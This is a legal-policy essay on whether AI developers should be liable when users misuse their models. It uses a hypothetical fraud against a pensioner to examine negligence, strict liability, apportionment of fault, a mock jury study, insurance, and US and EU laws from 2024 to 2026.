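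Any strict rule would be hard on developers of open-weight models, because they earn nothing from most downloads and cannot stop misuse afterwards. Supporters of liability can reply that the developer chose to publish the weights. The Future of Life Institute would make these developers strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. That seems long, because if a dozen other models can do the same thing a year later, the original release may have made little difference to an attack in year four. Ramakrishnan adds that open models can help defenders find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, a benefit that strict liability would ignore.

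The oldest objection to developer liability is that criminals should answer for their own crimes. They still would, because making the developer liable does not release the fraudster who misused its model, and the developer could try to recover from him what it had paid. But someone has to bear any loss he cannot repay, and if the developer was careless, it is hard to see why the victim should bear it. The objection is much stronger if the developer took every reasonable precaution.

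A developer that blames a jailbreaker may also have trouble proving that claim. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the developer would have to identify the user and show that he had defeated the safeguards.

### Harm too large to pay for

All of this assumes that the developer can pay, but a user who turned a model into a weapon might do more damage than any company could cover. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is for developers and policymakers who want to understand and reduce this exposure. According to the summary quoted in *AI Liability* (2024), the study covers large-scale harm, whether models inflict it or people use models to inflict it. A related Lawfare article notes that a developer can be negligent in how it builds, stores or releases a model. A company that let thieves copy its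 weights could therefore face claims over what the thieves did.

Liability is a weak deterrent once the harm exceeds a company's assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes for a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from his figures and assume that the developer loses everything if the catastrophe happens.

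| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Developer's cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer does best with the basic one, because the developer can never lose more than $5 billion.

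Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives a developer a significant incentive to do better, since a careful developer may escape liability altogether. His own figures support this only in part. If a court would excuse a developer that chose the advanced programme, the developer would pay only the $50 million for that programme, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would rather keep the basic programme and risk liability.

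Weil's answer is to make developers pay earlier. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weakness in a model helps users to sabotage small water systems, at a cost of $10 million each time. For every hundred such attacks, experts expect one on a big city that does $50 billion more damage than the developer could pay. The uncollectable harm per small attack is

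$50bn ÷ 100 = $500m

so a court would add about $500 million to the $10 million in compensation. Weil would reduce the extra sum if the cheapest way to stop the small attacks would do little to prevent the large one. Otherwise, a developer might fix only the problem that was costing it money.

Weil acknowledges that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened, so he looks mainly to legislatures to change the law. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is fifty times.

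The proposal also depends on small disasters coming before large ones. Weil conceded in a discussion below his article that it would not work very well if developers expected few such warnings. For that reason among others, he would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to persuade an insurer before training or releasing a risky model. The proposal would not affect the pensioner's case, because letter fraud is not a small version of a catastrophe.

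Ramakrishnan argues that under nearly every kind of liability, a developer that tests its model thoroughly creates records that a plaintiff can later use to show it knew of the danger. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because evidence of recklessness would still increase the damages. Larger punitive awards would make the problem worse. He concludes that the government, or independent experts, must be able to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

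*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the idea that tort law should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, making companies pay more than the actual harm can improve outcomes for ordinary losses, as Weil would expect. But for research aimed at reducing extreme risks, the model finds that liability cannot produce the best result and that regulation can do better.

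### Incentives along the supply chain

Other models look at how developers and deployers influence each other. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one developer that sells access to several competing deployers. Each deployer's cost of producing one unit of its product is

a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

where a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model and b the size of the cost that safety training can reduce. The deployer has k examples for safety training and the developer has n. The exponent ρ allows for the developer's examples being less relevant to any particular business, and β sets how quickly training pays off. If ρ is ½, about 10,000 of the developer's examples help a deployer as much as 100 of its own. But the developer's examples help every deployer at once.

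Tsoy finds that competition pushes deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because a deployer with lower costs can take customers from its rivals. The developer may spend too little, because it recovers its spending through access fees that it negotiates with each deployer, and the deployers keep part of the gain. For example, a safeguard worth $100,000 to a deployer might raise the fee by only $50,000.

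In the main version of Tsoy's model, deployers bear the whole cost of accidents. Tsoy reports that making the developer liable as well gives similar results. This is plausible, because companies that bargain freely can adjust the fee between them to reflect who has to pay. But a defrauded pensioner has no part in that bargain, and the fraud costs neither company much unless she can sue one of them or the publicity is bad. For misuse, it probably matters more that some company in the chain is liable than which one. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophes.

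*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) is a stronger warning against putting the whole burden on deployers. In its model, weak safety rules that apply only to companies adapting a general-purpose model can make the final product less safe than no rules at all. This happened in two of the three industries in one worked example, probably because the developer does less when it knows someone else must meet the standard. Applying rules to both developers and deployers avoided the problem. Tsoy's model does not produce this result, so the effect may depend on how each model treats costs and bargaining. Both papers concern regulation more than lawsuits, but courts that always excused developers would give them a similar incentive to do less.

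### Dividing the pensioner's $100,000

Suppose the pensioner wins her case and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the user, 20% to the developer and 10% to the small firm. How much she receives then depends on a liability rule that isn't specific to AI. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share.

| Defendant | Fault | Owes | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 70% | $70,000 | $2,000 |
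| Developer | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Small firm | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 100% | $100,000 | $32,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole $100,000 from any defendant that has the money. If the user pays his $2,000, she can demand the other $98,000 from the developer, which then has to recover what it can from the small firm.

Courts usually divide an unpaid share among the other defendants in proportion to their fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a 1983 California case in which two solvent defendants, 10% and 40% at fault, bore 20% and 80% of the loss. On that approach, the developer would cover two-thirds of the user's unpaid $68,000 and the small firm one-third, bringing their totals to about $65,300 and $32,700. If the firm went bankrupt, the developer would pay nearly all of the loss.

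That is a lot for a company that was 20% at fault, but the alternative leaves the pensioner, who was not at fault, with a $68,000 loss.

Many states compromise by imposing joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault. This doesn't help the pensioner, because only the user exceeds that threshold. She can demand the full $100,000 from him, but he has $2,000, so she still receives $32,000. The same will happen in most misuse cases, because juries will usually put most of the blame on the person who meant to do harm.

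Two exceptions in the Third Restatement are more useful to her. Under the first, a defendant that carelessly fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. Under the second, people who act together are jointly liable. Aiding and abetting usually counts as acting together, so her most promising claim might also let her recover her full damages. Not all states follow these rules, and legislatures can write their own. Colorado's, for example, has divided fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases.

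A jury also needs some basis for the percentages of fault it assigns. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* notes that when different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it, each one's part in a harm would be hard to prove. It suggests borrowing from the law on toxic waste cleanup, which requires companies to prove that they were not responsible. It also suggests reducing a developer's share of liability when a later company removes the safeguards.

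Yao would rely mainly on the record of what the user and the AI system did at each step. In the pensioner's case, it might show that the user made up the 12% return and the model made up the delighted retired teacher.

### The mock jury experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short stories, which produced 398 records. The stories were about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

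Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned how the law turns fault into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what their percentages would mean for each party.

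Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI itself at least once. Three of them at first divided the blame in the manuscript story the same way, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, one gave the AI's 15% to the company, and another raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

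If the company should absorb all of the AI's share of the blame, some of that share went to others in 71 of 97 records (73%). If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the victim or user received more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 records (27%). The lower figure is the better guide because courts usually divide a missing share proportionally. Even that figure may be too high, since people change their minds and no comparison group repeated the exercise with the AI still included.

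Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. If the fraudster is too poor to pay, moving ten percentage points of fault from the developer to the fraudster would therefore cost the pensioner $10,000.

The liability rules had little effect on how people assigned fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested four rules, including joint and several liability, under which a small change in fault can greatly change the payout. Together, the rules raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect. A few people did seem to adjust fault to reach a particular result. One raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would have to pay everyone's share, and justified this with a fact that was not in the story.

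Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without leading jurors to find fault where there is none. The evidence weakly supports this. For the 51% rule, the results do not rule out an increase of almost 15 points. The participants also decided alone, without lawyers hinting at who had money.

The experiment covers only unintended harms, so it provides little evidence of how jurors would treat a developer whose user set out to commit a crime. It also treats the developer and deployer as one company. In the kidnapping story, which is the closest to misuse, the researchers gave the company no part in causing the harm. In the group that tested joint and several liability, 44 of 52 records for that story show no fault assigned to the company in the second phase. If real jurors also assigned the company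 no fault, joint and several liability would not help the victim, because it applies only to a defendant with some fault.

### Contracts and insurance

Nguyen and colleagues leave the split of liability between developer and deployer to contract law because they think companies can negotiate it themselves. Large companies can, but the small firm in the example probably accepted the developer's standard terms. The Future of Life Institute says developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. The institute is campaigning for a bill on the subject, and its summary gives no figures.

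An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the small firm has indemnified the developer, the pensioner can still collect from the developer, because a contract between two companies does not bind her. But the developer can then recover the money from the firm. As long as the firm can pay, the developer loses its reason to improve the model, even if the court meant to give it one. If the firm cannot pay, the developer bears the loss.

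The model bill would void any contract that forces others to indemnify a frontier developer for the catastrophes it covers, and would exempt deployers from its strict liability. These provisions protect small firms, but a complete ban on such contracts would also stop a developer from recovering losses from a deployer that had ignored obvious abuse. The indemnities developers give their customers are usually narrow. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, announced in 2023, promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI tools produce, but it would not cover a claim by a victim of fraud.

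Insurance could compensate victims when the responsible party cannot, but it is poorly suited to misuse. The fraudster cannot insure himself against the consequences of his own fraud. The small firm's general liability policy would typically cover bodily injury and property damage, but the pensioner lost only money, so the firm would need a separate policy for professional or technology errors.

Even the general cover is becoming less certain. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest of them can refuse claims for bodily injury as well as for defamation. If the user lured the pensioner to an empty house and beat her, she would have a stronger negligence claim against the small firm, but the firm's insurer might not cover it.

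## Laws that impose, divide or block developer liability, 2024 to 2026

A legislature can override almost any of the rules that would decide the pensioner's case. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union considered proposals to greatly expand developers' liability for misuse and others to greatly reduce it. The most ambitious American proposals of both kinds have failed or stalled.

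| Measure | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | State penalties for carelessness that leads to a catastrophe | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Fault shared with deployers in discrimination cases | Enacted |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Product liability | Not passed |
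| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof for victims who allege fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective software | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 |
| RISE Act (federal) | Immunity when professionals use the model | Not passed |
| Texas AI governance act | No liability under the act for another person's violation | In force since January 2026 |
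| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for some catastrophes | Returned to committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans and outside audits | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House framework | No state penalties for a third party's unlawful conduct | A recommendation to Congress |

### California

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a chemical weapon or $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered harm that a model "materially enabled" as well as harm it caused, so a terrorist's crime would not have excused a developer that failed to take reasonable care. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

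The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue, but not victims. A court could then have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $200 million, the first fine could have been at most $20 million, which is small compared with the harms the bill addressed.

The bill would also have kept the original developer responsible for many copies of a model that other people had altered. Responsibility would have passed to whoever altered the model only if the extra training cost more than $10 million. Training away a model's refusals usually costs far less, so the bill would have been hard on developers of open-weight models.

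Liability for catastrophes was the most controversial provision of California's SB 1047, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and not by how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, but their report did not seriously discuss liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Californians injured by a developer's carelessness can still sue for negligence, because the veto left existing law in place.

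AB 316, a much smaller law, bars one defence in those ordinary lawsuits. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a company whose AI sales agent started deceiving customers might have argued that the agent's decision was a superseding cause, meaning an independent act that relieves the company of liability.

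AB 316 lets defendants keep their other arguments, including those about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A well-advised company will therefore argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do, which is similar to the argument the law bars. The law changes very little in misuse cases, because the developer wants to blame the person who misused the model, not the model itself.

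### Developers and deployers

Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. If a landlord screens tenants with a tool built on a developer's model, and the tool rejects applicants because of their race, the landlord and the developer each answer for their own part in the result. The closest case to misuse would be a landlord who deliberately set up the tool to exclude one group. Dividing fault should favour the developer here, as long as it had not designed or advertised the tool for that purpose. The law would not apply to the pensioner, because the fraudster robbed her and did not discriminate against her in a decision about housing or work.

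The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is broader. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, settling whether software counts as one. Victims and government lawyers could sue a developer over an unsafe design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. The bill also defines harm broadly, and if a court read the definition to include lost savings, the pensioner could avoid the rule on purely financial loss that defeats her negligence claim. She would still have to prove that a defect in the model caused the loss.

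The bill would treat some deployers as developers. A similarly structured bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would give a deployer a developer's liability if the deployer makes a "material and substantial change" to the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product contrary to the express warranty and that misuse is the proximate cause of the harm.

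The small firm in the example did neither. It wrote some standing instructions and failed to notice a fraudster, so under these rules the pensioner would mainly have to sue the developer. That might be sensible when the model should have refused, because the developer trains it to refuse, but less so when the failure was in monitoring accounts, which the firm is better placed to do.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let states hold the companies in an AI model's supply chain jointly and severally liable, so that victims could collect from whichever one had money. It would also stop treating the developer as the manufacturer once a third party had "substantially altered" the model. Developers of open-weight models would rely heavily on that exception. Courts would have to decide whether a criminal who trains away a model's refusals in an afternoon has substantially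 altered it. That change is a tiny share of the model's training, but it greatly affects safety, which seems the better measure.

### The European Union

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, which are laws that each member state must implement through its own legislation. One, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the victim proved that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court could often have presumed that the breach had influenced what the system did. That would have eased the problem of proof that Weil sees in opaque models.

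But the proposal would have done little about deliberate misuse. According to its preamble, it did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only supplies information or advice and a person then decides to act on it. The fraudster read the letter before he sent it, so a court would probably have traced the loss to his decision. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims based on a company's fault therefore still depend on national law.

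The other proposal became the Product Liability Directive of 2024. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, but the victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software, including AI systems, now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a company's server. Information is not a product, however, and the EU's Court of Justice had already held in *Krone* (2021) that bad advice did not make a newspaper defective. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. Dangerous text from a chatbot does not fit clearly under either rule,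 because software produces it but the information in it causes the harm.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the pensioner cannot use it to recover her $100,000. If the user lured her to an empty house and beat her, she could bring a claim, and several of the new rules would affect it.

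The developer would count as a component maker because its model is part of the small firm's app. If a defect in the model made the app defective, the pensioner could sue either company for her whole loss, which is simpler than the American rules on component suppliers and divided fault. If the firm paid, it could try to recover the money from the developer.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others is treated as its manufacturer. This would probably include a person who removes an open-weight model's safeguards and shares the modified model. That person can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect.

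The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the small firm built its app on such a model, the firm, not the model's developer, would be liable for the model's defects. The exclusion may not cover a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services.

Victims get some help with proof. A court must presume a product defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after being ordered to, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its connection with her injury, was likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

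The most important rule for misuse is that a company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. If a company's careless security let a hacker use a home robot to injure its owner, the company could not deduct the hacker's share of the damages, even if the hacker deserved most of the blame, though in many American states it could.

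That rule helps a victim only after she has proved a defect. A security hole is plainly a defect, but a model that writes a friendly invitation to lunch has done what any user would expect. The pensioner would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse when a user has described a plan to hurt someone. European judges will probably accept that argument when the request is obviously harmful and reject it when the request looks innocent, much as an American jury would under negligence.

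### Shields for professional tools and catastrophes

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use AI in their work for clients. If the model made an error, the client could sue the professional but ordinarily not the developer. In return, the developer would have to publish and update information about the model's capabilities, limits and instructions. The bill would not protect developers who acted recklessly or fraudulently.

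The reasoning is that a trained professional who knows the model's weaknesses can check its work. This has little to do with deliberate misuse. The fraudster in the example is not a licensed professional, and even if he were, a letter that deceives the pensioner as he intended would not be an error.

Texas's AI governance act, passed in 2025, forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage crime or self-harm, among other things. A company is not liable under the act because somebody else used its system in a forbidden way. This protection is limited, since only the attorney general can enforce the act and the protection does not block a victim's ordinary tort claim.

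The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, was the broadest liability shield that a state legislature considered. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. Their developers would not have been liable for a "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

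Those numbers are almost the same as the ones in the Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes, which would use them to impose strict liability. In Illinois they would have blocked liability instead. If a terrorist had used a model to make a nerve agent that killed 99 people and seriously injured no one else, the families could have sued a careless developer, but not if the agent had killed 100.

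The shield also left out most computer crime. If a hacker had directed an AI agent through a billion-dollar attack on a bank, the shield would not have applied, because the hacker had intervened meaningfully and had not used one of the listed weapons. The victims could have sued the developer under ordinary law, which the shield would have prevented if the agent had attacked the bank on its own.

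To qualify for immunity, a developer had to have not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and, at release, publish a report on its tests. The bill listed topics for the protocol to cover but set no minimum standard for the safeguards. The duty to follow the protocol ended at release, so a developer that later neglected its own monitoring might have kept its immunity unless the neglect was reckless.

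The publication requirements would not have applied to a model that the developer reasonably expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a suitable protocol would also have counted as compliant if it agreed to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models or gave a federal agency access for testing.

OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. An Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). That is a fair description of how the bill treated ordinary carelessness in the worst cases, but "all liability" exaggerates, since victims of smaller harms or of recklessness could still have sued. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable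 whatever their state of mind. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

By mid-May, OpenAI had backed away from the shield. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support it and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for approval, according to testimony reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). This explanation is not very convincing, because PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes the shield as the bill's central provision, and an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in comments to Wired in April. The Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that on May 22 the bill went back to the committee that assigns bills.

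By mid-May both companies had also endorsed SB 315, an audit bill that began as SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by July 6 (Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build the most advanced models. They must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks and, from 2028, pay for a yearly independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*).

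Victims cannot sue for violations of Illinois's SB 315. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will enforce it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that California and New York also leave enforcement of their AI safety laws to the state.

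The audits could still matter in private lawsuits. A family whose relative died in an attack might use a published audit to show that the developer had ignored its own plan. Outsiders usually can't get such good evidence of carelessness. A favorable audit would help the developer show that it had been careful. SB 315 thus gives a careful company some of the protection that supporters of safe harbors want, but a jury can still disagree with the auditor.

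### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House (2026) published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of recommendations to Congress. The framework recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Congress would do this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

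The framework would also let states keep enforcing general laws against developers, including laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. These two recommendations conflict in many misuse cases. For example, Oregon and Virginia are suing over Grok's sexual images under consumer protection laws, which are general laws, but xAI could answer that the states are penalising it for what its users did. Congress would have to decide which recommendation prevails.

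Much also depends on the meaning of "penalize", which covers fines but ordinarily not compensation for a victim. On that reading, Congress would limit what state officials could do, but the pensioner could still sue for her $100,000.

A developer would argue for a wider reading, citing *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The statute in that case barred states from adding their own safety "requirements" for certain medical devices. The Supreme Court held that it also blocked patients' negligence and strict liability claims, because the threat of damages can force a company to change a design just as a regulation can. "Penalize" is narrower than "requirement", so the pensioner has the better argument, but Congress could avoid years of litigation by choosing a clearer term.

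The framework partly addresses cases like hers by recommending that Congress strengthen law enforcement against AI-enabled scams that target the elderly. On the wider reading, the fraudster would be more likely to be arrested, but she would be less likely to get her money back.

### The gun makers' shield

*Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) compares the recommendation to Section 230 and to the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. Congress passed the arms act in 2005 after cities and victims had sued gun makers over shootings. It bars civil lawsuits against gun makers and sellers for harm caused by someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. This makes it a closer model than Section 230, which protects a service from liability for other people's words.

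The act has six exceptions. Three of them show what exceptions to an AI shield might look like.

| Exception | A gun case | A comparable AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent entrustment | A shop hands a gun to a customer who it should know is likely to shoot someone | The small firm keeps serving a user after reading his plan to hurt the pensioner |
| Knowing violation of a law on sales or marketing | A dealer helps a buyer falsify the purchase form | A developer knowingly advertises an image tool for illegal uses |
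| Defective product | A gun explodes in its owner's hand | An agent deletes its owner's files during ordinary work |

The exception for defects does not apply if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, because the law treats that act as the only proximate cause of the injury. A victim therefore cannot argue that the maker should have added a fingerprint lock, however cheap the lock. A liability shield for AI developers with the same rule would end nearly every lawsuit over missing safeguards against misuse.

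The exception for violations of other laws has produced the most litigation. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun companies over violence by drug cartels. It argued that the exception applied because the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to the cartels' buyers.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion followed *Taamneh* in looking for conscious, culpable participation in the crimes. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. The manufacturers mostly sold to wholesalers, who supplied the dealers, and the manufacturers' failure to police those dealers was not assistance. The gun designs that Mexico said appealed to cartel members also appealed to law-abiding buyers.

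A developer could use much of this reasoning even without a shield, since it also sells a general product through other companies and knows that some unidentified customers are criminals. But a developer that hosts its own model is closer to the crime than Smith & Wesson, because it can see a request and refuse it, while a gun maker cannot control what happens after the sale.

The Sandy Hook case ended differently. Relatives of people murdered at the Connecticut elementary school in 2012 sued Remington, whose Bushmaster rifle the killer had used. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court let them proceed with the claim that Remington had violated the state's unfair trade practices law by marketing the rifle for violent, illegal uses. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Other courts have read the exception more narrowly. A framework that preserves consumer protection laws would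 probably allow similar claims against developers, and plaintiffs would search the developer's advertising for anything like Grok's "spicy mode".

The gun comparison is weakest as an argument for copying the 2005 act. Gun dealers need a federal licence and must run background checks, so Congress protected an industry that already had rules about who could buy its product. Federal law requires nothing comparable of a company that offers a chatbot to the public. Guns and models are alike in that most of their users are lawful and would be among those harmed if lawsuits made the product worse. That similarity supports some limit on liability, but a fault requirement already provides one.

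### Whose conduct is a missing safeguard?

Suppose Congress enacts the White House recommendation word for word, and a defrauded pensioner alleges that the developer should have installed a cheap fraud filter. The developer says the pensioner wants to hold it liable for the fraudster's crime, but she replies that her claim is about its own decision to leave out the filter.

Both descriptions are accurate, because her loss would not have happened without both the missing filter and the fraud. Courts in negligence cases have traditionally favoured her description when the crime was foreseeable.

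Her reading, however, would give the new statute little effect, because American law already seldom makes a company pay for a stranger's crime unless the company was itself at fault. Judges try to avoid interpretations that leave a statute with no effect, so they might prefer the developer's. But the developer's interpretation could protect even a company that had read the letters and kept the account open. A workable liability shield would need a list of exceptions like the one in the arms act, and the framework has none.

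One possible test is whether the company could break the rule before anyone committed a crime. If a state required letter-writing apps to check for mass-produced investment letters, an app without the check would break the law from its first day, and a fine would punish only the company's conduct. The test works well for state enforcement but is less helpful for victims' lawsuits. Victims cannot sue until someone has hurt them, so every misuse case they bring involves a third party's crime.

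Tran similarly distinguishes narrow duties from broad ones. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. This kind of law would probably survive a federal shield, because compliance doesn't depend on what users do. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapt the safeguards to their behaviour would be easier to challenge as a penalty for what the users did. Tran expects state legislatures to respond by writing narrower laws.

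A shield that discouraged states from requiring developers to monitor accounts would be particularly bad for preventing misuse. It would leave states with fixed rules about what a model may write, which fraudsters can get around more easily than monitoring.

The framework might also block some narrow rules, because it would forbid states to "regulate AI development". A state could perhaps require an app to check its users' ages, but not require a developer to remove cyberattack material from training data. Safeguards added later to open-weight models do not last, so states would be unable to require the most durable precaution available for those models.

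Tran also refers to an established principle that companies are not liable for how third parties use legally marketed products. This overstates current law. Manufacturers must often design for foreseeable misuse, and the Georgia Supreme Court applied that duty to Snapchat's speed filter. Congress also passed a law shielding gun makers from liability for others' misuse of their products, which they would not have needed if the principle were settled.

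It seems better to treat a missing safeguard as the developer's conduct and ask whether leaving it out was reasonable. A developer that had taken every sensible precaution would win without immunity, but it would still have to pay for its defense. Supporters of immunity fairly object to that expense, but Congress could reduce it by letting judges dismiss weak claims early.

### Congress and the November elections

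Congress had already rejected a broader version of preemption in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Cooper and colleagues report that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who helped defeat the moratorium, declined to endorse the White House framework. Josh Gottheimer, co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, called the framework a "half-measure". Earlier in March, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers had asked the White House to stop trying to block state laws.

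Blackburn had released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days before the framework. Alston & Bird note that it differs from the framework on developers' liability and would repeal Section 230. The draft would also preserve any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Negligence and aiding and abetting are common law claims, so the pensioner would keep them against the developer, which could no longer raise Section 230 as a defence.

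House members have concentrated on safety rules for the largest developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). In exchange, it would restrict state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

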